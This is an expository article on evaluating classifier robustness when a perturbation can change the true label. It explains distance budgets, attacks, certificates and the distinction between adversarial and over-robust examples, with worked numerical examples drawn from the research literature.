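# Measuring classifier robustness when a perturbation can change the true label

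## What a standard robustness test measures and what it assumes

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance an image of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits. Research on robustness studies how consistent its output stays when someone alters the input slightly. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) change 20 of the 784 pixels in an image of a 3 from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, so that people now see a 5. Classifiers that are robust to alterations of this size still label it a 3. The standard test wrongly counts this as a success because it checks only whether the output has changed.

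A classifier that correctly labels an image of a 3 can make two kinds of error when the image is altered. It can change its answer while the image still shows a 3, or it can keep answering 3 after the image has become a 5. Standard tests are designed to detect the first error. Detecting the second requires the true label of the altered image, which must come from people or some substitute for them.

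### Distances, budgets and robust accuracy

In this section, f is the classifier under test, x is the clean input, y is its label and δ is the perturbation, so the altered input is x + δ. An image is a list of pixel values, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and δ is the list of changes to them. Researchers usually measure the size of δ in one of three ways. The ℓ0 distance is the number of changed pixels. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel. If δ raises one pixel by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, the ℓ0 distance is 2, the ℓ2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4.

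The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size a test allows, and the perturbation set contains every perturbation within that budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, sets an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each value may move by up to 8 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and all of them may move at once. If they all move by the full amount, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that the leaderboard allows in its ℓ2 test. Changing a single value from its minimum to its maximum has an ℓ0 size of only 1 but exceeds both budgets. A claim that a classifier is robust is therefore incomplete without a distance and a budget.

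Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which f gives the label y for every member of the perturbation set. Its complement, robust error, is

E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ],

where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if not, and E averages over the test inputs. The maximum makes this a worst-case measure: one bad alteration is enough to fail an input. Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 clean images right, and for 220 of those 920 some alteration within the budget changes the answer. Its robust accuracy is 70 per cent.

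The main method for raising robust accuracy is adversarial training. Each training step searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong prediction), then adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed input. In symbols, training minimises E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that a training iteration with the usual ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model reached 74 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a record at the time, while the best accuracy on clean images was close to 100 per cent.

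The label y in the training formula is the label of the clean input x. So if the perturbation budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, adversarial training trains the classifier to label that 5 as a 3.

### Three ways to locate a robust region

The robust region of an input is the set of altered versions for which the classifier makes the same prediction as for the original, and it ends at the prediction boundary. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness at x as the distance to the nearest point of that boundary, which is the size of the smallest perturbation e for which f(x + e) ≠ f(x). For a two-class linear classifier that decides by the sign of ⟨x, z⟩ + b, this distance is |⟨x, z⟩ + b| / ‖z‖. With z = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1), the numerator and denominator are both 5, so the boundary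 lies at distance 1 and no smaller ℓ2 change can alter the prediction.

Deep networks have no such formula. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly for the usual distances is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. In practice, researchers bound the distance to the decision boundary from above or below.

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts with a random perturbation inside the budget. It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, brings any that have left the budget back inside, and repeats. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each run only on the inputs where the earlier ones failed. The first two are versions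 of PGD with different losses. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class, and the fourth works without access to the model's gradients.

An attack that succeeds at distance 0.9 proves that the prediction boundary is at most 0.9 away. A failed attack doesn't prove that the boundary is farther away, since a better attack might have succeeded. Attacks therefore give upper bounds on both the distance and the robust accuracy. Some defences raise their reported robust accuracy by making the search harder without moving the boundary much, for example by depriving gradient-based attacks of useful gradients. Croce and colleagues exclude three such kinds of model from their leaderboard: those that have zero gradients, give random outputs, or run an optimisation loop each time they classify.

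A certificate proves that no allowed perturbation within some radius changes the prediction, so unlike an attack, it gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. If a certificate holds up to 0.6 and an attack succeeds at 0.9, the distance is between those values. The certified radius is often much smaller than the true distance, particularly for models not trained for certification, so RobustBench reports only attacks.

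*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the defender receives the altered input and must show that the unknown clean one would have had the same prediction. A certificate must therefore cover the ball of clean inputs from which the received one could have come. With ℓ2 distance, this ball has the same shape as the attacker's, but if the attacker may insert words into a text, the defender has to consider deletions.

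The third approach varies properties of the scene instead of using pixel distances. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, render three-dimensional models of objects such as chairs and cups from different camera angles and record the score an image classifier gives to the correct class. With two angles, the scores can be charted on a grid, but eight parameters at 180 samples each would require about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ images. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore start from a single setting of these parameters and grow a box around it. At each step, their algorithm evaluates the score at the corners of the box, and in one version also at the corners of a slightly larger box, then moves the sides to include settings with high scores and exclude those with low ones. They aim to find a box in which the scores are high on average and vary little.

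They divided the average volume of these boxes by the volume of the whole space of angles, using 100 shapes from ten classes and four starting points. Top-1 error is the share of ordinary test images for which a network's top prediction is wrong.

| Network | Average box, share of angle space | Top-1 error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
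| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

InceptionV3 was the most accurate of the four networks and had the smallest boxes. Its charts also contained what Hamdi and Ghanem call traps, which are patches of failure in the middle of a region where the network was otherwise confident. The algorithm checks scores only at a box's corners, so it can miss a trap in the interior. The boxes are therefore estimates and, unlike certificates, do not prove robustness. The percentages also depend on which angles and shapes the analyst chose, so they are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute values.

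### Why the shortest distance is not enough

Attacks and certificates usually produce one number per input, the distance to the nearest point of the prediction boundary. In high dimensions, the boundary is normally close to the input in one direction and very far away in others. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is flat enough, the distance to it in a random direction is on the order of √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of input values. For the ImageNet photographs they used, √d is about 400. If the search is confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor is √(d/m), so an attacker limited to a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum. Measurements on four networks, with subspaces down to that size, agreed with the prediction to within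 about 10 per cent on average.

Two inputs can also be equally far from the decision boundary but differ in how likely noise is to change their predictions. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) shows pairs of points in the plane, each inside a cloud of likely measurement noise. In one drawing, both points are equally far from the boundary, but the boundary bends differently around them, so noise is more likely to change the prediction for one than for the other. In another, one point is much nearer to the boundary than the other, but its prediction is no more likely to change because only a narrow range of directions leads across the boundary.

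Experiments with real classifiers used two small datasets, Iris and Ionosphere, with 10,000 random perturbations drawn around each test point. Ranking the test points by shortest distance gave a partly different order from ranking them by the probability of a changed prediction. The sampling method suits only inputs with few features, but the geometrical argument does not depend on it.

The shortest distance measures how far an image must move in the classifier's most fragile direction before the classifier changes its answer. The path from the 3 to the 5 probably runs in a different direction. Even if the shortest distance is small, the classifier may keep its original answer along that path well past the point where the digit has changed.

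### The assumption about the label

The distance to the prediction boundary doesn't depend on true labels. Etmann and colleagues find this convenient because the distance can be estimated on unlabelled data. But it also means that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust by this measure, even though it is useless, as Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) note in a footnote in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

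Their main example shows why people nonetheless want the distance to be large. The task is to tell images with one vertical line from images with one horizontal line, and every pixel in the vertical images is also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can score perfectly by adding up the brightness. But in the two-by-two-pixel version with a brightness offset of 0.05, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 is enough to reverse its answer, and no linear classifier with perfect accuracy does better. A quadratic classifier that responds to the line's direction changes its answer only when the perturbation largely turns the line. Here the better classifier does have the larger distance. But once the line has turned, the correct label has changed too, so a classifier that still gave its original answer would be wrong.

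Tests with a perturbation budget use the true label, but only that of the clean input. They assume that no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. Croce and colleagues state this assumption openly and take their budgets from the literature, where researchers chose them so that the label should stay the same. Tramèr and colleagues write it as a condition on an ideal labeller, who must give x and x + δ the same class whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

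If no perturbation in the set changes the true label, keeping the original answer is always correct and robust accuracy measures what it should. If the set crosses the true-label boundary, robust accuracy scores some answers incorrectly. For example, when a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still answers 3 gets credit for its mistake on what is called an over-robust example, while a classifier that correctly switches to 5 is penalized.

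A robustness certificate does not protect against perturbations that change the true label. Tramèr and colleagues examined a model proven to be at least 87 per cent accurate on MNIST under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4, and found changes within that bound that made people read a different digit. The proof is correct about the model's predictions but does not cover whether the image still shows the same digit. They also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of exactly the same size left the bird plainly visible, so no single ℓ2 limit can allow the noise and exclude the pineapple.

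How serious this is depends on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that about one in ten of the images AutoAttack produced against their best model no longer fit the original label. The assumption that perturbations preserve the label is therefore a fair approximation at that budget, though not strictly true.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected to the standard rules on different grounds. They could not find a real attacker who needs the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, so even a norm that perfectly matched human perception would have a weak security rationale. Croce and colleagues concede part of this. They call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and point to uses outside security, such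 as transfer learning and interpretability. Robustness does seem necessary when the perturbations are too small to change the true label, but when a perturbation does change it, a good classifier has to change its prediction too.

### Two meanings of "semantic robustness"

The phrase "semantic robustness" has two different meanings. Hamdi and Ghanem use it for tests that vary a meaningful property of the scene, such as the camera angle, while the label is supposed to stay fixed. Their renderer keeps the object the same, and they report that colleagues in the laboratory recognised one teapot from every angle. The phrase can also concern whether the perturbation changed what the input means. "Semantics-aware robustness" is a clearer name for this second sense, which counts robustness only up to the true-label boundary.

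A semantic perturbation does not necessarily change the true label. Turning the camera around a teapot is a semantic perturbation, but the object is still a teapot. Changing 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5 is an ordinary pixel perturbation, yet it does change the label. A high score on Hamdi and Ghanem's test is therefore no evidence that a classifier would label the 5 correctly.

### What current benchmarks assume

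The assumption that perturbations within the budget leave the true label unchanged remains standard in 2025 and 2026. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 trained models on seven image datasets, measuring both worst-case robustness and probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations within the budget for which the prediction is correct. An image with one harmful perturbation among a million harmless ones fails the worst-case test but scores almost 100 per cent on the probabilistic one. Both measures count a prediction as correct if it matches the clean image's label. The finding that adversarial training generally improves both measures, while somewhat reducing clean accuracy, therefore depends on the same assumption as the older results.

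The customary perturbation budgets are also still in use. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes 8/255 as the common choice for natural-image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, but uses 4/255 for its own medical images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as modelling assumptions and warns that a norm ball is not a complete theory of perceptual similarity, yet its definition of an adversarial example still compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the original label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* follows the usual convention that a larger certified radius means stronger robustness, and sets no limit beyond which a larger radius stops being better.

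Under this convention, a model that labels every attacked image correctly can score below the leaderboard's maximum. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right about CIFAR-10, people would score only about 90 per cent on the attacked images, and a model could get the remaining 10 per cent only by giving images labels that no longer fit them.

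## Telling adversarial from over-robust examples with a reference

A classifier f is tested on a clean input x and an altered version x′. A reference g, which may be a group of people, an optimal classifier or a rule, stands in for the true label. This gives two predictions, f(x) and f(x′), and two reference labels, g(x) and g(x′). Definitions of a robustness failure differ in which of these four they compare, and only a definition that uses g(x′) can tell an adversarial example from an over-robust one.

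### What to compare the new prediction with

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare f(x′) with. An attack succeeds if some x′ within the budget meets the condition:

- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ g(x)
- error region: f(x′) ≠ g(x′)

The prediction-change condition is the one behind the distance to the prediction boundary. The corrupted-instance condition is used in the usual formula for robust error, with the clean label y in place of g(x). Its name reflects the idea that x′ is a damaged copy of x and that the classifier should recover the original's label. That may be the right aim for a picture garbled in transmission, but it is the wrong one if the classifier should identify what the altered picture shows. The error-region condition applies to that second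 case. The error region, also called the disagreement region, is the set of all inputs on which f and g disagree.

The three conditions coincide if f is right about every clean input and no alteration within the budget changes the true label. If only the label assumption holds, the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions still agree. If the label assumption fails, the corrupted-instance condition no longer establishes that f is wrong about x′. For example, a classifier identical to g has no error region, so no attack can succeed against it under the error-region condition, but it can look fragile under either of the other two because its answer changes where the true label changes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about robust accuracy, which it describes as a measure of stability, not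 correctness.

Diochnos and colleagues also calculated how much the choice of definition matters for a simple family of rules. The input is a string of random bits, and the answer is yes exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires bits 1 and 2, while the learned rule requires those two and 18 others. On average, an attacker has to flip 10 bits to change the learned rule's answer, about 7.75 to make it differ from the true answer for the original input, and only about 1 to make it wrong about the altered input. The last number is so small because the learned rule answers no to nearly every input, so setting bits 1 and 2 to 1 makes the true answer yes while the learned rule usually still answers no.

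The general formulas show the same pattern. If the learned rule requires k bits, its average distance to a changed prediction is k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ, which grows with every unnecessary bit. The average distance to an error is at most one more than the number of bits in the shorter of the two rules. So by the prediction-change measure, a rule becomes more robust as it requires more bits and predicts yes on fewer inputs, whether or not those bits are necessary.

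### Requiring the true label to stay the same

The error-region condition finds both adversarial and over-robust examples but does not separate them. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) isolates the adversarial ones by adding a condition on the reference g. It defines a perturbation δ within the budget as adversarial for f if f labels the clean input x correctly, g gives x and x + δ the same label, and f gives x + δ a different label.

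Their argument for the change uses two nearby points, x in class 1 and x + δ in class −1. A classifier that labels both correctly must change its prediction somewhere between them, so x is close to its prediction boundary. Under the older definition, this makes the classifier less robust, and accuracy then seems to reduce robustness. With the added condition, δ is no longer adversarial because it changes the true label, so classifying both points correctly doesn't lower the classifier's measured robustness.

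Suggala and colleagues turn the definition into an error rate, the adversarial risk:

R_adv(f) = E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with g(x + δ) = g(x) of ( 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ g(x) } − 1{ f(x) ≠ g(x) } ) ].

The difference is 1 when f was right before the perturbation and wrong after it. If f was already wrong, the difference is at most 0, which the zero perturbation achieves, so the input adds nothing to R_adv. R_adv is therefore the share of inputs for which an adversarial perturbation exists.

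Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, impose a stricter condition. They assume that the true label depends on an underlying score, and they call an attack consistent only if this score stays exactly the same. In a two-dimensional example, the true class is the sign of the first coordinate, which is also the score, and a linear classifier predicts the sign of 4x₁ + 3x₂. The classifier is right at the input (0.75, 0), and the nearest point on its boundary is (0.27, −0.36), at a distance of 3/5 = 0.6. The first coordinate is still positive there, so a perturbation that goes slightly past this point is adversarial in the sense of Suggala and colleagues. But it lowers the score from 0.75 to about 0.27, so it is not consistent. A consistent attack can change only the second coordinate, and it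 has to move a distance of 1 to reach the boundary.

With a budget of 0.8, this input has an adversarial perturbation but no consistent one. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable a classifier is to label-preserving perturbations, while ordinary robust error gives an upper bound. Their stricter condition lets them derive exact formulas. For two linear rules and ℓ2 distance, a consistent attack exists if the budget times the length of the part of w perpendicular to the true weights is at least |⟨w, x⟩|, where w is the classifier's weight vector. In the example, the perpendicular part is (0, 3), which has length 3, and |⟨w, x⟩| is also 3, so a budget of 1 is enough. If w points in the true direction, the perpendicular part is zero and no consistent attack exists at any budget. For measuring real classifiers, though, an unchanged label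 seems the better condition, since few tasks come with a known score.

### Examples on which the prediction stays but should not

None of these refinements detects a classifier that keeps its answer after the true label has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an x′ that the reference labels differently from x while the network's response stays the same. The response may be the final class, the full list of class scores or the activity of some inner layer. The definition sets no limit on the distance between x and x′, and it does not require f to be right about x.

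Tramèr and colleagues narrowed the definition of invariance-based examples. They consider only the final class, require the model to classify the original input correctly, limit the distance to ε, and require x′ to have a label. For the opposite failure, they kept the customary definition, a changed prediction within ε of a correctly classified input, and assumed that the true label stays the same. So only the invariance-based definition uses the reference label of x′. If the assumption holds for every perturbation up to ε, invariance-based examples exist only beyond ε, so the two failures occur at different distances. If it doesn't hold, a correct change of prediction can be counted as an adversarial example.

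Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) use the reference to define both adversarial and over-robust examples in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. Their inputs are graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, and the classifier classifies one node. An attacker may add or remove a limited number of edges. The definitions apply to any kind of input, where x is the clean input and x′ is a member of the perturbation set.

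The altered input x′ is an adversarial example for f if

1. f(x) = g(x), so the clean prediction is correct;
2. g(x′) = g(x), so the perturbation preserves the true label;
3. f(x′) ≠ g(x), so the classifier changes its prediction.

It is an over-robust example for f if

1. f(x) = g(x), so the clean prediction is correct;
2. g(x′) ≠ g(x), so the perturbation changes the true label;
3. f(x′) = g(x), so the classifier keeps its prediction.

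No x′ can be both for the same x, because the second conditions contradict each other. The definitions are also mirror images. Exchange f and g in the definition of an adversarial example, and the result is the definition of an over-robust one. The over-robust risk follows from R_adv by the same exchange:

R_over(f) = E [ max over x′ in the perturbation set with f(x′) = f(x) of ( 1{ g(x′) ≠ f(x) } − 1{ g(x) ≠ f(x) } ) ].

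A search for adversarial examples holds the true label fixed and looks for a change in the prediction, which a program can compute with little compute time. Finding over-robust examples requires changing the true label while the prediction stays fixed, so the search has to attack the reference. If the reference is a group of people, each attempt takes human time.

The table lists every combination of answers for an image of a 3 that may turn into a 5, with a classifier that chooses between 3 and 5. In one extra row, the classifier has a third class, 8, and chooses it. "Yes" means that the column's condition counts x′ as a failure.

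| True label, before → after | Prediction, before → after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | no | no | no | correct |
| 3 → 3 | 3 → 5 | yes | yes | yes | adversarial example |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 3 | no | no | yes | over-robust example |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 5 | yes | yes | no | correct change |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 8 | yes | yes | yes | wrong, but in neither category |
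| 3 → 3 | 5 → 5 | no | yes | yes | ordinary error |
| 3 → 3 | 5 → 3 | yes | no | no | ordinary error |
| 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | no | yes | no | ordinary error |
| 3 → 5 | 5 → 3 | yes | no | yes | ordinary error |

Standard robust error follows the corrupted-instance column, which is why it passes the over-robust example and fails the correct change.

The row with the 8 fits neither category. The digit has become a 5, and the classifier has changed its prediction but picked the wrong new class. This is not an adversarial example, because the true label changed, and not an over-robust one, because the prediction changed too. The case cannot arise with two classes, which is the setting Gosch and colleagues use. Diochnos and colleagues describe the definition of Suggala and colleagues as a hybrid that requires f(x′) to differ from both g(x) and g(x′). That description is fair for two classes, but with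 three or more the hybrid would include the 8, while the definition of Suggala and colleagues excludes it. Anyone measuring robustness on ten digits or a thousand kinds of object should therefore report such cases separately, or at least state how they are counted.

### Inputs the classifier gets wrong before any change

The last four rows of the table have the same category regardless of what happens after the perturbation. Suggala and colleagues and Gosch and colleagues both reason that if f disagrees with g on the clean input, ordinary accuracy already counts the mistake. Counting it again as a robustness failure would attribute to the perturbation an error that existed before it. The other two labels would also make little sense in the later rows. If a classifier labels a 3 as a 5 and still answers 5 after the image has become a 5, its answer is now correct, but not because it followed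 the change.

Muthukumar and colleagues call a perturbation adversarial if it preserves the true label and f misclassifies the result, even if f also misclassified the clean input. A misclassified clean input therefore has an adversarial perturbation of size zero. Vilucchio and colleagues define both a consistent robust error, which includes inputs that were misclassified from the start, and a consistent boundary error, which includes only inputs that become misclassified under attack. The consistent boundary error never exceeds the consistent robust error, which never exceeds the ordinary robust error.

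In the earlier example of 1,000 images, 80 original mistakes and 220 successful attacks made the robust error 30 per cent. Suppose that an alteration that preserves the true label is enough to fool the classifier on 170 of those 220 images, and that only alterations that also change the label fool it on the other 50. Adding the 170 to the 80 original mistakes gives an error of 25 per cent. Counting the 170 alone gives 17 per cent, the share of images that a label-preserving attack turns from right to wrong. All three rates describe the same classifier, so readers can learn little from a reported rate unless they know which of the three it is.

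The stricter count requires a correct clean prediction. A two-class classifier that always gives the opposite of the reference's answer never meets this condition, so it has no adversarial or over-robust examples, and both risks are zero. Gosch and colleagues use this classifier to prove that low values of both risks do not imply a low ordinary error. The two risks are therefore meaningful only alongside ordinary accuracy.

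### Two edges of one region

The relation between adversarial and over-robust examples is easy to see when the inputs are numbers on a line. Suppose the true label is "left" below 0 and "right" from 0 upwards, but the classifier predicts "left" below 0.3 and "right" from 0.3 upwards. The disagreement region is then the stretch from 0 to 0.3, where the true label is "right" and the classifier predicts "left". Suppose also that the budget is 0.4.

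A test that starts from −0.2 covers every point from −0.6 to 0.2. For this starting point, the true-label boundary at 0 is the near boundary, 0.2 away, and the prediction boundary at 0.3 is the far boundary, 0.5 away and outside the test's range. Points between 0 and 0.2 are over-robust examples, because the true label has changed but the classifier still predicts "left".

From 0.5, the test covers 0.1 to 0.9. Going left, it crosses the prediction boundary at 0.3 but stops before the true-label boundary at 0. Between 0.3 and 0.1, the classifier predicts "left" although the true label is still "right", so these points are adversarial examples. The boundaries are again 0.2 and 0.5 away, but the prediction boundary is now the nearer one.

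Each of these bounded tests therefore finds one edge of the same region, which is why Gosch and colleagues argue that a full picture of a classifier's robustness needs both. The altered input 0.15 appears in both tests, as an over-robust example relative to −0.2 and an adversarial example relative to 0.5, but the classifier's mistake is the same. Jacobsen and colleagues had already observed, for perturbations of any size, that the same input can be both kinds of example, depending on the reference point.

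From each of the two starting points, the classifier is wrong on a quarter of the stretch tested, 0.2 out of 0.8. The standard test still passes −0.2, because the prediction never changes, and fails 0.5, where it does. Conventional robustness is the distance over which the prediction stays the same, which is 0.5 at −0.2. Semantics-aware robustness is measured only up to the true-label boundary, so at −0.2 it is 0.2. At 0.5 both are 0.2, because the prediction changes before the true label does.

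Even with a larger budget, the test still needs a reference. With a budget of 0.6, the test from −0.2 reaches 0.4, past both boundaries. The standard test now reports a failure, but the failure it finds is between 0.3 and 0.4, where the classifier correctly predicts "right". It still counts the actual errors, between 0 and 0.3, as successes.

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.4 would assign contradictory labels to points between 0.1 and 0.2, because it would extend the label "left" from the starting point at −0.2 up to 0.2 and the label "right" from the starting point at 0.5 down to 0.1.

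### What adversarial examples leave undiscovered

Gosch and colleagues show that tests for adversarial examples can miss over-robust examples. If every disagreement region had clean, correctly classified inputs within reach on both sides, each over-robust example would also be an adversarial example when approached from the other side. But this does not always hold, and their counterexample is a constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer. If its clean prediction is correct, a perturbation cannot change it, so it can never meet both the first and the third condition for an adversarial example. It therefore has no adversarial examples, whatever the reference or budget.

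A classifier with no adversarial examples can still have over-robust examples. Suppose a classifier on the line labels every input "left". Starting from −0.2, every altered input between 0 and 0.2 is over-robust. None of these inputs is adversarial relative to any starting point, because the classifier already mislabels every input whose true label is "right". A classifier identical to g has no adversarial examples either. The adversarial risk is therefore zero for both the best classifier on this line and one that ignores its input, but their over-robust risks differ.

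Ordinary accuracy would usually tell them apart too, provided the data include inputs on the right, since the constant classifier gets all of those wrong. Suppose instead that all the data lie below −0.1, but the true label of any input above 0 would still be "right". The constant classifier, the classifier with its boundary at 0.3 and the perfect classifier then all have full accuracy. None of them has an adversarial example at a budget of 0.4, because there is no correctly classified clean input on the right to start from. Only a search for over-robust examples, starting from points such as −0.2, distinguishes them.

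Gosch and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which one class lies in a part of the input space where data are unlikely. They report that some of their own results fit it, with classifiers that had both high adversarial robustness and high over-robustness. They argue that mistakes on such unlikely inputs matter because safety-critical uses require correct behaviour on rare events, and an attacker can produce inputs that do not occur naturally. Conversely, if all the data lay above 0.3, only adversarial examples would reveal the region.

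Even with data on both sides, a bounded test can find an edge only if a clean input lies within the perturbation budget of it. On the line with the prediction boundary at 0.3 and a budget of 0.4, finding adversarial examples requires a clean input between 0.3 and 0.7, and finding over-robust ones requires a clean input between −0.4 and 0. A sparse test set can easily have inputs in only one of these intervals.

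A single input can also have both kinds of example near it. Gosch and colleagues draw a case in the plane where the true class boundary and the classifier's boundary cross close to a clean point. In a numerical version of this case, the clean input is at (0, 0) and each coordinate can change by up to 0.4. The true label changes when the first coordinate exceeds 0.2, and the prediction changes when the second coordinate exceeds 0.2. Then (0, 0.3) is an adversarial example, (0.3, 0) is an over-robust one, and at (0.3, 0.3) the prediction correctly changes with the true label. A test without a reference would count every point with a second coordinate above 0.2 as adversarial, although the prediction is correct in a quarter of that area. It would also miss the over-robust area, which is as large as the truly adversarial one.

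### Why the search needs a limit

The definition of Jacobsen and colleagues lets x′ lie anywhere. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this makes the search trivial if only the final class has to stay the same. Given an image of an 8, one can search the unaltered test images for any other digit that the classifier labels 8. That digit has a different true label and the same prediction, so it meets the definition. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on the 10,000 test images of MNIST makes 100 mistakes, and each would be an invariance-based example for every correctly labelled image of the class it was mistaken for. The search would therefore measure ordinary test error and reveal nothing about the original 8.

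Adversarial examples have the same problem without a budget. If the classifier labels one particular 8 as a 3, that image counts as an adversarial example for every other 8, because changing any of them into it preserves the true label. A budget limits the size of the change, so an adversarial example found within it shows that the classifier makes a mistake close to the original input.

Jacobsen and colleagues left the distance open because they wanted to know which information a network discards. They built an image classifier that turns an image into as many numbers as the image has values, without losing information, so it can also run backwards. A few of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. They took the scores from one ImageNet photograph and the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like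 the second photograph but had exactly the first one's scores for all 1,000 classes, which is a stricter condition than an unchanged class. The network performed about as well as the widely used VGG19, with 29.5 per cent top-1 error against 28.7. A search by gradients also produced unlike images with nearly identical scores in a standard network, ResNet152.

An ordinary misclassified photograph would almost never match another's scores on all 1,000 classes, so the unlimited search isn't trivial here. In a further experiment, the inputs were points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and the reference was a simple rule that labelled each point by its sphere. The trained network classified the points with 100 per cent accuracy, yet within certain planes through the space, any point could be moved from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. These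 examples could not have come from ordinary test errors, because the network made none. But moving a point from radius 1 to radius 10 covers a distance of at least 9, so it does not show that the network is wrong about anything near the original point. Unlimited searches are useful for studying which changes don't affect a network's predictions, but measuring robustness around given inputs requires a bounded search.

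### Inputs without a label

A perturbation can also destroy the digit without making a new one. If it turns a 3 into a grey smear, people no longer see a 3, so in a sense the label has changed. But a digit classifier must still output one of ten digits. If the smear counted as a changed label, a classifier that kept answering 3 would be over-robust, even though no other digit would be correct either.

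Tramèr and colleagues therefore let the reference put such inputs in an extra "garbage class". In an invariance-based example, the true label must change to another proper class, not the garbage class, as when the 3 becomes a 5. Muthukumar and colleagues similarly exclude such inputs by requiring the altered input to lie within the task's domain, because nobody asks the classifier to label inputs outside it. But the domain should not be limited to inputs that resemble the data. Tramèr and colleagues stress that people can agree on the label of many images that would never appear in a training or test set, and altered images are often like this.

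The exclusion should apply to adversarial examples as well. Under the usual definition, a classifier that changes its answer from 3 to 8 on the smear has failed, even though the smear shows neither digit. The requirement g(x′) = g(x) removes this case, since a smear does not have the same label as a 3. Neither measure covers a classifier's confidence in inputs that show no digit. Labelling a smear as a 3 with near certainty may be a serious fault in a system that reads cheques, but finding it requires a classifier that can decline to answer and a test of when it does.

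## Choosing who or what decides the true label

The definitions of adversarial and over-robust examples work with any reference g, but the results depend on which g the tester picks. Gosch and colleagues distinguish g from an oracle, an ideal source that gives the true label of every altered input. Testers rarely have an oracle, so they need a substitute. The main options are a panel of people, the Bayes optimal classifier of a known distribution, a trained model stronger than the one under test, and a rule or edit whose effect on the label is known in advance. These options differ in cost and reliability, and they do not all measure the same thing.

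### Two meanings of "true label"

Suppose a classifier predicts a scientific paper's topic from its words and citations, and someone adds two citations to the record. The paper's topic hasn't changed, but anyone who sees only the altered record may now have good reason to guess a different one. The "true label" can mean either the paper's actual topic or the topic that the altered record best supports.

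The same prediction can be right under one meaning and wrong under the other. Suppose a paper's words make biology four times as likely as physics, and each citation of a physics paper triples the odds of physics. After one added citation, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of biology, but after two they are 9 to 4 in favour of physics. If g gives the most likely topic, a classifier that still answers "biology" after two citations is over-robust. If g gives the actual topic, and the paper is about biology, the same answer is correct, and a classifier that switches to physics has been fooled by an adversarial example.

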